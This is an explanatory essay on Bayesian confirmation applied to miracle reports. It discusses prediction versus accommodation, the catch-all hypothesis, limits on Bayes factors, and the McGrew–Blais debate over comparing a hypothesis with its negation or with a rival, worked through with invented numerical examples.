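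This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and needs no special rule about when a hypothesis was devised. In the second case, the evidence includes the fact that somebody wrote down the results beforehand, which is much more probable if that person has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. In his version, it hardly matters whether someone predicted the tosses or watched them, because anyone can see the pattern that makes tails the natural guess for the hundredth toss.

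Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, distinguishes strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself, from weak predictivism, the view that it is a symptom of something else that is good. He finds the strong version mysterious, since no current theory of justification makes the support for a claim depend on how someone came up with it. Many defend the weak version but disagree about what prediction is a symptom of. Peter Lipton argued that a scientist who already knows the right answer has a motive to fudge the theory until it fits. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, warn that data contain random errors, and someone who fits a theory to the data too closely will fit the errors as well.

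Being devised after the evidence can also count in an explanation's favor. Dellsén argues that when a hypothesis is devised to fit existing data, nobody is likely to have doctored the data to support it. The clinic's staff could hardly have altered the man's file to suit an explanation that nobody had yet suggested, whereas people who already expected a healing could have shaped their record to support one.

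Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, gave 101 members of the public a medical case. One doctor names a disease and predicts which three of 20 routine tests will be positive. Another sees the same three results and names a different disease. Participants rated the doctor who made the prediction as more reliable. They also rated that doctor's diagnosis as more probable, though this result was less clear. When they explained their probability ratings, 29 favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the diagnosis made after the tests, and 59 had no preference. Many of the 29 said that the prediction showed expertise, which is close to Maher's argument.

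Indirect evidence about a theory is most useful when the theory itself is hard to examine. A successful prediction, for example, is reassuring when a theorist will not say how the theory was built. But the sceptic's story about the clinic is short and fully stated, so the family can ask directly how often clinics misread scans and lose reports.

### Facts that fix a parameter

Colin Howson used an example to show how accommodation can look inferior to prediction for reasons unrelated to timing. Suppose, for illustration, that two theories each have a prior of 10%. One entails the evidence. The other leaves open a number (a free parameter) with ten equally probable values, only one of which makes the theory entail the evidence. Someone who sees the evidence and fills in that value has a hypothesis that fits perfectly, but its prior is only 1%. Given the evidence, the theory that needed no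 adjustment is therefore ten times as probable. The prior would still have been 1% if someone had picked the right value in advance by luck.

The philosopher John Worrall's account centres on free parameters. The wave theory of light, for example, does not by itself determine the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can work it out by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. In Worrall's view, these measurements support the version of the theory with that wavelength, but only if there is already some reason to accept the wave theory. They do not support the wave theory itself. Once the wavelength is fixed, a correct prediction about a different experiment supports both that version and the wave theory.

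On this account, it does not matter whether the facts were known before the theory. Astronomers knew about Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, yet Worrall notes that all serious commentators count it as important support for general relativity, because the theory explains the orbit without any special adjustment. The planted fossils are different, because creationism does not predict which fossils will be found, and its defenders had to learn this from the rocks.

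Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, gives an example that resembles the missing laboratory report. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that a giant comet had passed close to the earth and caused catastrophes described in the Bible, such as the parting of the Red Sea. Some cultures that kept good records at the time did not mention any such catastrophes. Velikovsky's explanation was that these cultures had been so traumatised that they forgot. He used the gaps in their records to decide which cultures had supposedly suffered amnesia, so those gaps could not also be evidence for the comet.

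Worrall holds that facts used to choose a version of a theory give no support to the main theory. In Bayesian terms, this is too strong as a general rule. If a theory has ten equally probable versions and one of them entails the evidence, the theory gives the evidence a probability of at least 10%. The evidence then favours the theory over any rival that gives it a probability of 1%, even though someone used the evidence to choose the version. Worrall is right when the rival makes the evidence just as probable.

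Schindler thinks Worrall conflates two accounts. One objects that a theorist used the evidence to construct the theory, which gives new evidence a real advantage, because nobody can use evidence they do not yet have. The other objects that the theory has a free parameter, in which case how the theory was constructed is irrelevant. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters and argues that Maher never finds a scientifically significant way in which it does.

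### A survey of scientists

Philosophers have usually studied famous episodes in science to find out what scientists think about prediction. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler instead surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, recruited through email lists, social media and heads of department. All had a doctorate or were studying for one. The online questionnaire asked them to choose one of three answers about evidence and one of three about ad hoc hypotheses.

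| | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers of science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New phenomena that a theory correctly predicts are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| New and known phenomena count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena that a theory explains are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Theorists should never use ad hoc hypotheses | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
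| Theorists can use them in certain circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |

Scientists who chose "certain circumstances" most often specified that the hypothesis should help to develop a new theory, and many also wanted it to be testable, temporary or the only one available. Respondents were also asked what identifies an ad hoc hypothesis, besides being introduced to save a theory from refutation. The most common answer in all three groups was a lack of independent empirical support, which about 60% of the scientists and 67.5% of the philosophers accepted.

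The majority for prediction is small, and there was no such majority among social scientists. The survey also does not show why people preferred prediction, because Schindler deliberately left open whether the known phenomena had been explained in an ad hoc way. A respondent could have chosen prediction because it is better in itself or because it rules out fudging. The participants were also volunteers, who may have had an unusual interest in such questions. Even a larger majority would not strengthen the family's complaint about lateness, since scientists could be right to treat prediction as a useful sign even if timing does not matter in itself.

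### Assigning a prior after the fact

Devising an explanation after the evidence does not change its prior, but it does make the prior harder to estimate. Before the hospital scan, nobody had any credence, or degree of belief, in the story of the misread scan and the lost report, because nobody had thought of it. Whoever estimates what credence would have been reasonable already knows how things turned out, and events often look more predictable in hindsight. A sceptic may find it obvious that clinics make mistakes like this, while the family may find the story absurd.

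A related difficulty is known as the problem of old evidence. Bayes' theorem can be written as

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

If everyone already knows E, then P(E) and P(E|H) are both 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(H|E) = P(H), so E cannot raise the probability of any hypothesis. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, objects that Mercury's orbit could not then count as evidence for general relativity. A miracle report could also never support an explanation that someone proposed after reading it.

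Howson's solution is to use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing E. People do this in practice when they ask how likely a report would have been if no miracle had occurred. Glymour (1996) argues that such hypothetical degrees of belief lead to incoherence, and it is hard to say what a physicist would believe about gravity without knowing Mercury's orbit, since so much else in astronomy is connected with it. The clinic case is easier, because someone can set aside one patient's file and still know a great deal about scans, infections and laboratories.

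### Three safeguards

One way to limit the effect of hindsight is to estimate the probability of each part of the story from other cases. Suppose audits at similar clinics find that 20 of every 1,000 such diagnoses are wrong, and that laboratory reports go missing for 5% of patients whether or not the diagnosis is right. Then about one patient in 1,000 has both a wrong diagnosis and a missing report. That low figure does not refute the sceptic's story, because the report is missing on the family's account too, and 49 patients in every 1,000 have a real tumour and a missing report. Before anyone looks at the hospital scan, the odds of a mistake against a real tumour are 1 to 49, the same as if nobody had mentioned the report. If badly run clinics are prone both to misread scans and to lose reports, the odds of a mistake are higher than 1 to 49.

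The auditors need to identify mistaken diagnoses by some means other than the tumour's disappearance, such as tissue samples. If they counted every vanished tumour as a mistake, their figure would include any real healings. The sceptic also cannot set the prior from the error rate among patients whose tumours vanished. That rate would be much higher, but using it would count the man's clear lungs twice, once in the prior and again as the evidence under discussion.

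Another safeguard is to build the explanation on part of the evidence and test it on the rest. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who have the same data. Annie fits her theory to all of it, while Penny fits hers to the first part and correctly predicts the rest. If nobody can inspect the theories, Penny's success is a reason to trust hers more, because it suggests that she did not overfit. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's method gives it no extra support.

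The sceptic could follow Penny's example and send the clinic's original scan to a radiologist who knows nothing about the healing. Suppose the radiologist would see an infection in 70% of scans that clinics had misread, but in only 7% of scans of real tumours. The odds of a mistake would then rise tenfold if the radiologist saw an infection and fall to about a third if the radiologist saw a tumour. The sceptic can test the lost report separately, since the laboratory may have kept a copy.

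Bayes' theorem gives the same final answer whatever order the evidence comes in, so withholding some of it from the sceptic guards against bad judgement but doesn't strengthen the evidence. The precaution works only if the sceptic doesn't know what the withheld evidence contains. With an old report, both sides may already have read every surviving document, which would leave neither side anything to predict.

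Finally, one can count how many equally detailed stories the sceptic could have told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. A sceptic can be in a similar position. If the laboratory report had been in the file and confirmed the cancer, the sceptic could have said that the laboratory mixed up two samples. If the radiologist had seen a tumour, the sceptic could have said that the clinic swapped two patients' scans. A sceptic with a story for every possible file will always have one that fits, so the fit alone is unimpressive.

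Counting the possible explanations can also help the sceptic. Explanations that would have fitted different evidence leave less prior probability for the one that fits the evidence we have. But any other mistakes that would have produced the same evidence make that evidence more likely if no miracle occurred.

The count is rather arbitrary, because anyone can turn one story into five by specifying the weekday the report went missing. Worrall describes the same problem with an urn of 50 balls, each black or white. If every possible number of white balls is equally likely, the probability of exactly 25 is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If each ball is equally likely to be black or white, it is about 11%. Nothing about the urn makes one of these the correct way to count. A long list of possible stories is a good reason to distrust one that easily fits the evidence, but the laboratory's records are a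 much better guide to the probability that a report went missing.

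## How probable is the evidence if the event did not happen?

The man's clear lungs and incomplete file could have several explanations other than a miracle. A scan may have been misread and a report lost, the clinic may have swapped two patients' scans, or the tumour may have shrunk by itself, as a few do. To calculate a Bayes factor for the healing, the family needs the probability of the evidence if no miracle took place, and that probability must take all of these explanations into account.

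### An average with weights

Divide not-H into subhypotheses A1, A2 and so on up to An, chosen so that exactly one of them is true if H is false. Then

P(E|not-H) = P(E|A1) × P(A1|not-H) + P(E|A2) × P(A2|not-H) + ... + P(E|An) × P(An|not-H)

In each product, a term like P(E|A1) is the likelihood of the evidence on that subhypothesis. A term like P(A1|not-H) is the subhypothesis's weight, meaning its probability if H is false, before taking E into account. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the likelihoods. The empty doorstep calculation was a short version of this, in which only a thief and a careless courier contributed to the sum.

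Suppose a parish newsletter reports that a statue wept on Good Friday, and let H be the hypothesis that it wept miraculously. The figures below are invented.

| If there was no miracle | Weight before the report | Chance of the report | Contribution to the average | Probability after the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing unusual happened | 99.89% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.3% |
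| Moisture condensed on the face | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0002 | 69% |
| Someone faked the tears | 0.01% | 90% | 0.00009 | 31% |

The contributions add up to about 0.00029. If a miracle would certainly have led to the report, the Bayes factor in favour of a miracle is about 3,400. The report is much more probable given fakery than given condensation, but fakery contributes less than half as much because its weight is a tenth as large.

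The weights must be set without using the report. A sceptic who used the last column instead would count the report twice and get a Bayes factor of only 2.4. The weights also depend on what one treats as background knowledge. Someone who already knows that the statue's face was wet can rule out the first row, and condensation then has 91% of the weight. The newsletter then adds little evidence for a miracle, but the wet face has already raised the prior odds, so the final odds are almost the same.

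### The ordinary course of events

*The Argument from Miracles* (Timothy and Lydia McGrew, 2009) applies this reasoning to the resurrection. The McGrews' hypothesis, R, is that Jesus rose bodily from the dead in about AD 33. Their evidence is the women's reports of an empty tomb and a risen Jesus, the disciples' testimony, and the conversion of Paul. They argue that these facts are far more probable given R than given not-R. They do not try to show that R is probable on all the relevant evidence, which would require considering other evidence about whether God exists.

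The McGrews warn that a sceptic does not necessarily make progress by finding a subhypothesis of not-R that fits a fact F. Suppose an auxiliary hypothesis guarantees F but has a probability of only 0.000001 given not-R. It contributes 1 × 0.000001 to the weighted average that gives P(F|not-R). The other contributions cannot be negative, so the auxiliary shows only that P(F|not-R) is at least 0.000001. If R gives F a probability of one half, the auxiliary's contribution is negligible by comparison. The McGrews accept that the auxiliary could matter if R also made F extremely improbable, but they call the strategy hopeless when R gives F even a moderately high probability.

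The McGrews argue that most of the probability under not-R belongs to the hypothesis that Jesus died and nothing special happened afterwards, rather than to theories of hallucination, conspiracy or a wrong tomb. Many people die without anyone coming to believe that they have risen. Sceptics rely on the regularity of death when they give R a low prior, and the McGrews point out that the reports were also very improbable beforehand. The "nothing special happened" hypothesis does not explain the reports, so the more probable it is given not-R, the lower P(F|not-R) becomes.

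If the ordinary course of events has 99.9% of the weight under not-H and almost never produces such evidence, then P(E|not-H) is at most about 0.1%. Evidence that H makes certain therefore favours H by at least about 1,000 to 1. The McGrews are right that anyone who looks only at the stories designed to explain the evidence will miss this. But the same calculation applies to any striking report, true or false. If the prior probability that the statue miraculously wept is one in a billion, a Bayes factor of 3,400 raises it to about one in 290,000, and condensation remains the most probable explanation.

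Lydia McGrew has since made the same point with the moon landing. In a December 2025 post, which Brian Blais quotes in *How to Inflate your Bayes Factor with Nothing* (2026), she asks what we should expect if nobody had ever landed on the moon. The most probable result is that there would be no video, no interviews with astronauts and no pictures of the flag. A conspiracy theory explains why these things exist, since that is what its inventors designed it to do. But a conspiracy is very improbable even if nobody landed, so it does little to raise the probability of the evidence. (Blais objects that the weight of "nothing happened" cancels out as soon as one multiplies by the prior odds.)

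McGrew (2025), in the comments on *Bayesian analysis, the resurrection, and a partition*, adds that the Bayes factor should measure the specific evidence for the moon landing, such as the video and the interviews, and that what people know about the technology of the time belongs in the prior. This separation is sensible, but it means that a conspiracy theory can be harmless to the case for the moon landing but seriously weaken the case for an event with a much lower prior.

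### The ceiling on a Bayes factor

The inequality behind the McGrews' example also limits how strongly the evidence can support H. Let T be a tailored alternative that has probability c given not-H and guarantees E. T contributes 1 × c to the average, and nothing else in the average can be negative, so

P(E|not-H) ≥ c

P(E|H) cannot be greater than 1. Dividing it by P(E|not-H) therefore gives

P(E|H) / P(E|not-H) ≤ 1/c

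If an alternative T has a probability of one in a million given not-H and guarantees all the evidence, the Bayes factor for H therefore cannot exceed one million, however much evidence there is. The next table shows how including such an alternative changes a calculation that had left it out, assuming that H makes the evidence certain.

| Bayes factor without the alternative | Bayes factor with the alternative |
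| --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.99 |
| 10,000 | 9,901 |
| 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 999,001 |
| 1 trillion | 999,999 |

Someone can ignore the alternative when claiming a Bayes factor of 100, but not when claiming a trillion. If H has a prior probability of one in a billion, a Bayes factor of a trillion raises its probability to 99.9%, while a factor of a million raises it only to 0.1%.

The McGrews write in *A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection of Jesus of Nazareth* that a subhypothesis with a low prior given not-R "does little to help" not-R explain the evidence, F. They compare the subhypothesis's 0.000001 with P(F|R), but how much it helps not-R, and so changes the Bayes factor, depends on how large that number is compared with the rest of P(F|not-R). If the other ways of getting F without a resurrection add up to 0.01, another millionth makes no noticeable difference. If they add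 up to a trillionth, the subhypothesis makes F a million times more probable given not-R, and the Bayes factor a million times smaller.

The ceiling also lets a reader check a claimed Bayes factor. The McGrews put the factor for the women's reports at 100 and call this conservative. If R makes the reports certain, a factor of 100 means that their probability given not-R is 1%, so no alternative that guarantees the reports can have a probability above 1% given not-R. This requirement is fairly modest, and a reader can judge whether each alternative meets it. For a factor of a billion, the limit would be one in a billion. The McGrews multiply the factors for several facts to reach a much larger total, and the ceiling applies to that total too if one story could account for all the testimony.

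Suppose that if nobody had landed on the moon, there would have been a one in 10,000 chance of a conspiracy that produced all the evidence we have. The Bayes factor for the landing then cannot exceed 10,000, no matter how many films and interviews there are. But someone who knew in July 1969 that a rocket had left for the moon with a crew might already have put the probability of a landing at 50%. A Bayes factor close to 10,000 raises that to about 99.99%. With a prior of one in a billion, the same Bayes factor gives a probability of only about one in 100,000. The moon landing therefore shows why a tailored story can fail to weaken a strong case, but it is a poor guide to events that were extremely improbable beforehand.

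McGrew doubts that there is always an alternative that makes all the evidence as probable as H does. The doubt is reasonable, since a studio that could fake the film might still have failed to keep its staff quiet. But an alternative that gives E a probability of q, even if q is less than 1, still contributes q × c to the probability of E if H is false, so the ceiling is 1/(q × c). Adding the assumption that all the staff kept quiet raises q but lowers c by at least the same factor, so the extra detail never lowers the ceiling.

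McGrew allows for one hypothesis that always fits, namely that H is false and E came about "somehow", though she does not think it explains anything. This hypothesis guarantees the evidence, but its probability given not-H is P(E|not-H), so nobody can use it to work out the ceiling without already knowing the number they are trying to find.

### Alternatives nobody has listed

The weights must add up to 1, so any list that might be incomplete needs a final entry for everything else. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all.

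When the McGrews discuss the women's reports, they try to avoid a catch-all category for unlisted explanations. They argue that if there was no resurrection, either someone had moved the body, the women went to the wrong tomb, their senses deceived them, or they made the story up. This list is complete if the Gospels preserve what the women actually said, which the McGrews assume from the start. But "someone had moved the body" covers any person with any motive, including people and motives that no writer has ever suggested. The four categories therefore still contain unlisted possibilities, and an estimate for each category has to include them.

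*The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints a debate about the catch-all from a meeting of statisticians, first published in 1962. Leonard Savage said that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" was likely to be particularly vague, but thought the method workable as long as one could honestly regard "something else" as rather improbable. George Barnard said that nobody knows how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", because one can calculate the probability of data only under a well-defined hypothesis.

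Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. It might turn straight into vapour without melting, but a chemist can still calculate which melting points are most probable if it has one. Dennis Lindley agreed that all such results are conditional on the hypotheses people have thought of, and said that if somebody proposed a brilliant new one, "of course we bring it in". Barnard objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of hypotheses are not necessarily comparable. Two pennies might each have a one-third probability of being fair, but if the statistician considered different alternatives for each, there is no reason to treat them alike. A more basic drawback of the conditional approach for miracles is that a Bayes factor calculated on the assumption that one of the listed alternatives is true compares H with that list and not with the negation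 of H.

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Wesley Salmon called the likelihood on the catch-all "totally intractable". The catch-all includes theories not yet invented. Some of these would make the evidence certain, but the likelihood is an average over all of them, and estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists asked whether light was a wave or a stream of particles and did not seriously consider that both theories might be wrong. David Brewster had found that certain gases block light of very precise wavelengths, which neither theory could explain. The explanation turned out to involve the structure of atoms and helped to overthrow classical physics, so Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong.

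Salmon's solution was to compare only theories that somebody has stated. The catch-all then drops out of the calculation, but the result shows only which of two theories is more probable, and both may be very improbable.

The catch-all can matter even when its probability is tiny. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, prove that omitting sufficiently improbable theories changes P(E|not-H) by only a tiny amount. But that amount can be many times larger than everything else in the average. They imagine an urn of a million billion balls and 26 theories about its contents, labelled A to Z. Theory A has a probability of about a half, B about a quarter, and so on down to Z at about one in 67 million. On theory Z every ball has the letter Z on it, while on each of the others only one ball does. If a ball drawn at random is a Z, theory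 Z becomes almost certain and the probability of theory A falls below one in a million. But someone who leaves out X, Y and Z, because together they have less than a millionth of the probability of not-A, will still give theory A a probability of 50%.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore very improbable theories if at least one theory in the calculation makes the evidence fairly probable, or if none of the omitted theories does. A miracle hypothesis usually makes the evidence fairly probable, but including it does not justify ignoring other improbable theories if its own prior is minute. Suppose the miracle has a prior of one in a billion, an omitted alternative has a prior of one in 100 million, and both make the evidence certain. The alternative is then ten times as probable as the miracle after the evidence. Fitelson and Thomason's full calculation avoids the mistake of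 ignoring such an alternative because it multiplies each theory's likelihood by its prior.

Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagrees with several philosophers who have concluded that nobody can rationally assign the catch-all a probability. She describes someone who has received a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. On her view, standard Bayesian reasoning can represent what happens when this person learns that short stories exist, and the catch-all doesn't prevent this. She also says that giving the catch-all an imprecise probability, a range of values instead of a single number, deserves attention, and a range is often enough for an argument about a miracle.

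### How far the catch-all widens the range

P(E|not-H) can sometimes be estimated without listing the alternatives to H. The makers of a pregnancy test can try it on thousands of women who are known not to be pregnant and count the positive results. The false positive rate is P(E|not-H), and it includes errors whose causes nobody has identified. The record of ordinary false testimony can provide a similar estimate for some miracle reports, since error, fraud and exaggeration are familiar and do not depend on undiscovered physics.

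But such a record can support only a limited Bayes factor. If 1,000 comparable cases have produced no false report, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of false reports is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing this way that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion cases. Anyone who claims a Bayes factor of around a billion must therefore obtain it indirectly, for example by multiplying smaller factors and arguing that the items of evidence are independent.

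Without such a record, one can still calculate how much difference the catch-all could make. Let L be the sum of the contributions from the listed alternatives, and let u be the weight of the catch-all. The likelihood of the evidence on the catch-all is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. So

L ≤ P(E|not-H) ≤ L + u

Suppose H makes the evidence certain, and the catch-all adds at most u = 0.001 to the probability of the evidence if H is false. If the listed alternatives contribute 0.01 to that probability, the Bayes factor is between about 91 and 100, so the catch-all hardly matters. If they contribute only a billionth, the Bayes factor could be anywhere from about 1,000 to a billion. The evidence supports H in both cases, but in the second the catch-all leaves the strength of that support very uncertain.

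When somebody thinks of a new alternative, its weight moves from the catch-all to the list. This can lower the top of the Bayes factor's range but not the bottom, provided u was large enough to begin with. A believer who gives the lower figure has therefore already allowed for alternatives that sceptics have not yet proposed.

Barnard might reply that nobody knows u either, and he pointed out that the probability of the unlisted hypotheses could be anything up to 1. That is a serious problem for a fundamental theory in physics, but less so for an event in one town on one weekend, because we have much experience of how often nothing unusual happens. The McGrews' claim about "nothing special" helps to limit the catch-all, which can have no more than the probability left over by the ordinary course of events. But they claim only that the ordinary course has most of the probability. To keep u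 below a billionth, they would have to be 99.9999999% sure that, if there was no resurrection, either nothing special happened or one of the listed alternatives did.

The McGrews say that no algorithm exists for choosing these numbers, and that a person who finds the evidence weak has not simply made an arithmetic error.

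## Should a claim be compared with its negation or with its best rival?

Anyone who finds P(E|not-H) too hard to estimate can instead compare the miracle with one specific explanation, such as a stolen body followed by hallucinations. Lydia McGrew thinks this comparison hides how strong the evidence is. Brian Blais, a scientist who blogs about religion, thinks McGrew's method makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They argued about this in blog posts and videos in 2025 and 2026, where they also argued about whether the disciples' testimonies are independent. They get the same answer when they apply Bayes' theorem to the same numbers.

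### How two rivals can gain from the same evidence

In March 2025 McGrew argued that people should compare the resurrection with its negation rather than with a "best naturalistic alternative". Such an alternative might combine a theft of the body, a hallucination by Peter and some invented Gospel stories. A sceptic chooses these parts because they would produce the evidence, so the evidence may be about as probable on the alternative as on the resurrection. The Bayes factor between the two is then close to 1, and the evidence appears to give the resurrection no support.

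The missing parcel example shows what is wrong with that conclusion. The doorstep is certain to be empty if either the neighbour or a thief took the parcel, so the Bayes factor between these two hypotheses is 1. Yet finding the doorstep empty raised the probability that the neighbour took the parcel from 20% to 71%, and the probability that a thief took it from about 3% to 11%. Both probabilities rose because the customer could rule out the most probable alternative, that the parcel was still on the doorstep.

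McGrew also warns that the odds between two hypotheses do not determine the probability of either one unless one of them must be true. For example, it may be that neither the neighbour nor the thief had anything to do with the empty step. If we know only that the neighbour is six times as probable as the thief, the neighbour's probability could be about 71%, or it could be 6%, with the thief at 1% and the wrong street at 93%.

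### Why "nothing happened" cancels out

Blais replied in May 2026 with a calculation based on the moon landing. Let H be the landing, M a conspiracy to fake it, and N the hypothesis that nothing happened. Blais assumes that exactly one of the three is true, so not-H consists of M and N:

P(not-H) = P(M) + P(N)

M's share of not-H is therefore P(M) / [P(M) + P(N)]. Blais also assumes that the films and interviews would never exist if nothing had happened, so P(E|N) is 0. Only M then contributes to the weighted average that gives the probability of the evidence:

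P(E|not-H) = P(E|M) × P(M) / [P(M) + P(N)]

Dividing P(E|H) by this average gives the Bayes factor:

P(E|H) / P(E|not-H) = [P(E|H) / P(E|M)] × [P(M) + P(N)] / P(M)

The more probable N was beforehand, the larger this Bayes factor becomes. But N also lowers the prior odds of H, which are

P(H) / P(not-H) = P(H) / [P(M) + P(N)]

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. The sum P(M) + P(N) is now both above and below the line, so it cancels:

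P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|M)] × [P(H) / P(M)]

N has dropped out, and what remains is the comparison between the landing and the conspiracy.

Blais suggests checking this with invented figures. The landing has a prior of 1%, the conspiracy 5% and "nothing happened" 94%. The evidence has a probability of 100% given the landing, 50% given the conspiracy and 0% given "nothing happened".

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
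| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H (landing) | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 28.6% |
| M (conspiracy) | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 71.4% |
| N (nothing happened) | 94% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.035. Blais recommends this procedure because it works for any number of hypotheses and keeps their priors visible.

McGrew's method starts with the negation. M makes up 0.05/0.99, or about 5.05%, of the probability of not-H, so P(E|not-H) is half of that, about 2.53%. The Bayes factor is 1/P(E|not-H), or about 39.6. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives posterior odds of 0.4, or a probability of about 28.6%. Comparing H with M alone gives a Bayes factor of 2 and prior odds of 1 to 5, so the posterior odds are also 0.4.

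In comments on her March post, McGrew used Blais's rounded Bayes factor of 39 and calculated about 0.28. She said the odds form shows immediately that the evidence raises the probability of H but not enough to overcome the prior odds. She conceded that a perfectly clear comparison with a tailored alternative would give the same final result, but she doubted that anyone could make one, because every embellishment that makes the alternative fit must also lower its prior.

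That danger is real, but using the negation does not remove it. McGrew needs the probability of the conspiracy given that nobody landed, while Blais needs its unconditional probability. In the example these are 5.05% and 5%. The two numbers are almost identical whenever H is very improbable beforehand, as critics take a miracle to be. Someone who forgets to allow for the embellishments will get both wrong. McGrew's method has a practical advantage when records show how often such evidence arises without H, because nobody then has to estimate the conspiracy's probability separately.

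### Where the factor of 39.6 comes from

Blais says that including N artificially boosts the Bayes factor, and that McGrew's insistence on a partition is therefore moot. We can illustrate this complaint by giving N more and more of the prior probability while keeping M five times as probable as H.

| Prior of N | Prior odds of H | Bayes factor for H | Posterior of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 to 5 | 2 | 28.6% |
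| 94% | 1 to 99 | 39.6 | 28.6% |
| 99.4% | 1 to 999 | 399.6 | 28.6% |
| 99.9994% | 1 to 999,999 | about 400,000 | 28.6% |

Someone who saw only the third column would think the evidence in the last row far more impressive than in the first, yet H ends up equally probable in both. Blais finds this suspicious. He appeals to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle that equivalent states of knowledge should lead to equivalent probabilities, and says that adding N changes nothing about what we know.

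But the rows describe different states of knowledge. In the first row, someone already knows that there was either a landing or a conspiracy, while in the second, that person thinks it 94% probable that nothing happened (N). The Bayes factor is larger in the second row because the evidence also rules out N. Ruling out N raises the odds of H from 1:99 to 1:5, a factor of 19.8. The evidence is also twice as probable on H as on M, which raises the odds from 1:5 to 2:5. Multiplying 19.8 by 2 gives 39.6.

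The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats the undermining of competitors as central to how evidence supports a hypothesis, and the factor of 19.8 is support of this kind. That factor gives no reason to prefer the landing to the conspiracy, however, because eliminating N helps the conspiracy too. Only the factor of 2 favours one over the other. A Bayes factor against the negation combines the two effects, so 39.6 alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

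Blais's word "inflate" fits a different mistake, that of taking the prior odds from one row of the table and the Bayes factor from another. Suppose a believer reasons that something must have happened, puts the prior odds of H against the only other explanation at 1 to 5, and multiplies by 39.6 to get a probability of 89%. The believer has ruled out N twice, once in the prior and once in the Bayes factor. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by starting with prior odds of 1 to 99 and multiplying by 2, the Bayes factor against the conspiracy alone. That gives H only 2%, because the sceptic has counted N against H in the prior but left out the evidence against N.

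People who have known about a miracle report since childhood can easily make either mistake. They find it hard to say how probable the miracle was before the report, and may instead use how probable it seems compared with other explanations of the report.

### What a Bayes factor measures

McGrew's main defence is that the strength of the evidence for H is distinct from the probability of H. She mentions three of the several measures of this strength that philosophers have proposed. The difference measure subtracts the prior of H from its posterior. The r measure divides the posterior by the prior. The L measure, which she and Timothy McGrew favour, is the likelihood ratio P(E|H)/P(E|not-H), called the Bayes factor here.

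Applied to Blais's example, the measures disagree about whether the evidence did more for the landing or for the conspiracy.

| | H (landing) | M (conspiracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior minus prior | 27.6 points | 66.4 points |
| Posterior divided by prior (r) | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Likelihood ratio against its own negation (L) | 39.6 | 47.5 |

By McGrew's preferred measure, the evidence supports the conspiracy more strongly than the landing, even though the landing makes the evidence twice as probable. This is because the measure compares each hypothesis with its own negation. The negation of the landing includes the conspiracy, which gives the evidence some probability. The negation of the conspiracy includes the landing, which makes the evidence certain but has such a low prior that it adds less to the probability of the evidence under that negation. The r measure favors the landing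 by exactly 2 to 1, the ratio of the two likelihoods.

The argument for the L measure is that it does not change with the prior of H. Suppose a reader thinks the landing was 50% probable beforehand but keeps the ratio of the conspiracy to "nothing happened" at 5 to 94. The difference measure rises from 27.6 points to 47.5, and the r measure falls from 28.6 to just under 2. L is still 39.6, and the reader can multiply it by even prior odds to get a posterior of 97.5%. Blais's 28.6% would not help this reader, because it is the posterior for someone who started at 1%.

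This is a common reason for reporting likelihood ratios. In a later paper, the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman quote the statisticians James Berger and Donald Berry, who thought an investigator need only show how the data change a reader's initial probability. Fairfield and Charman note that readers who find a hypothesis less plausible than its author does will demand stronger evidence.

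But McGrew overstates how cleanly the L measure separates the evidence from prior beliefs. The measure does not depend on the prior of H, but it depends on how the prior probability of not-H is divided among the alternatives. Two people could agree that the evidence has probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three hypotheses and still get different Bayes factors. The Bayes factor is 10 for someone who gives a conspiracy 20% of the probability of not-H, and 200 for someone who gives it 1%. The likelihood ratio between the landing and the conspiracy is 2 for both. An apologist who reports a single Bayes factor against not-R has therefore made contestable judgements about how probable theft, fraud and delusion are, and readers need to see those judgements before using the number.

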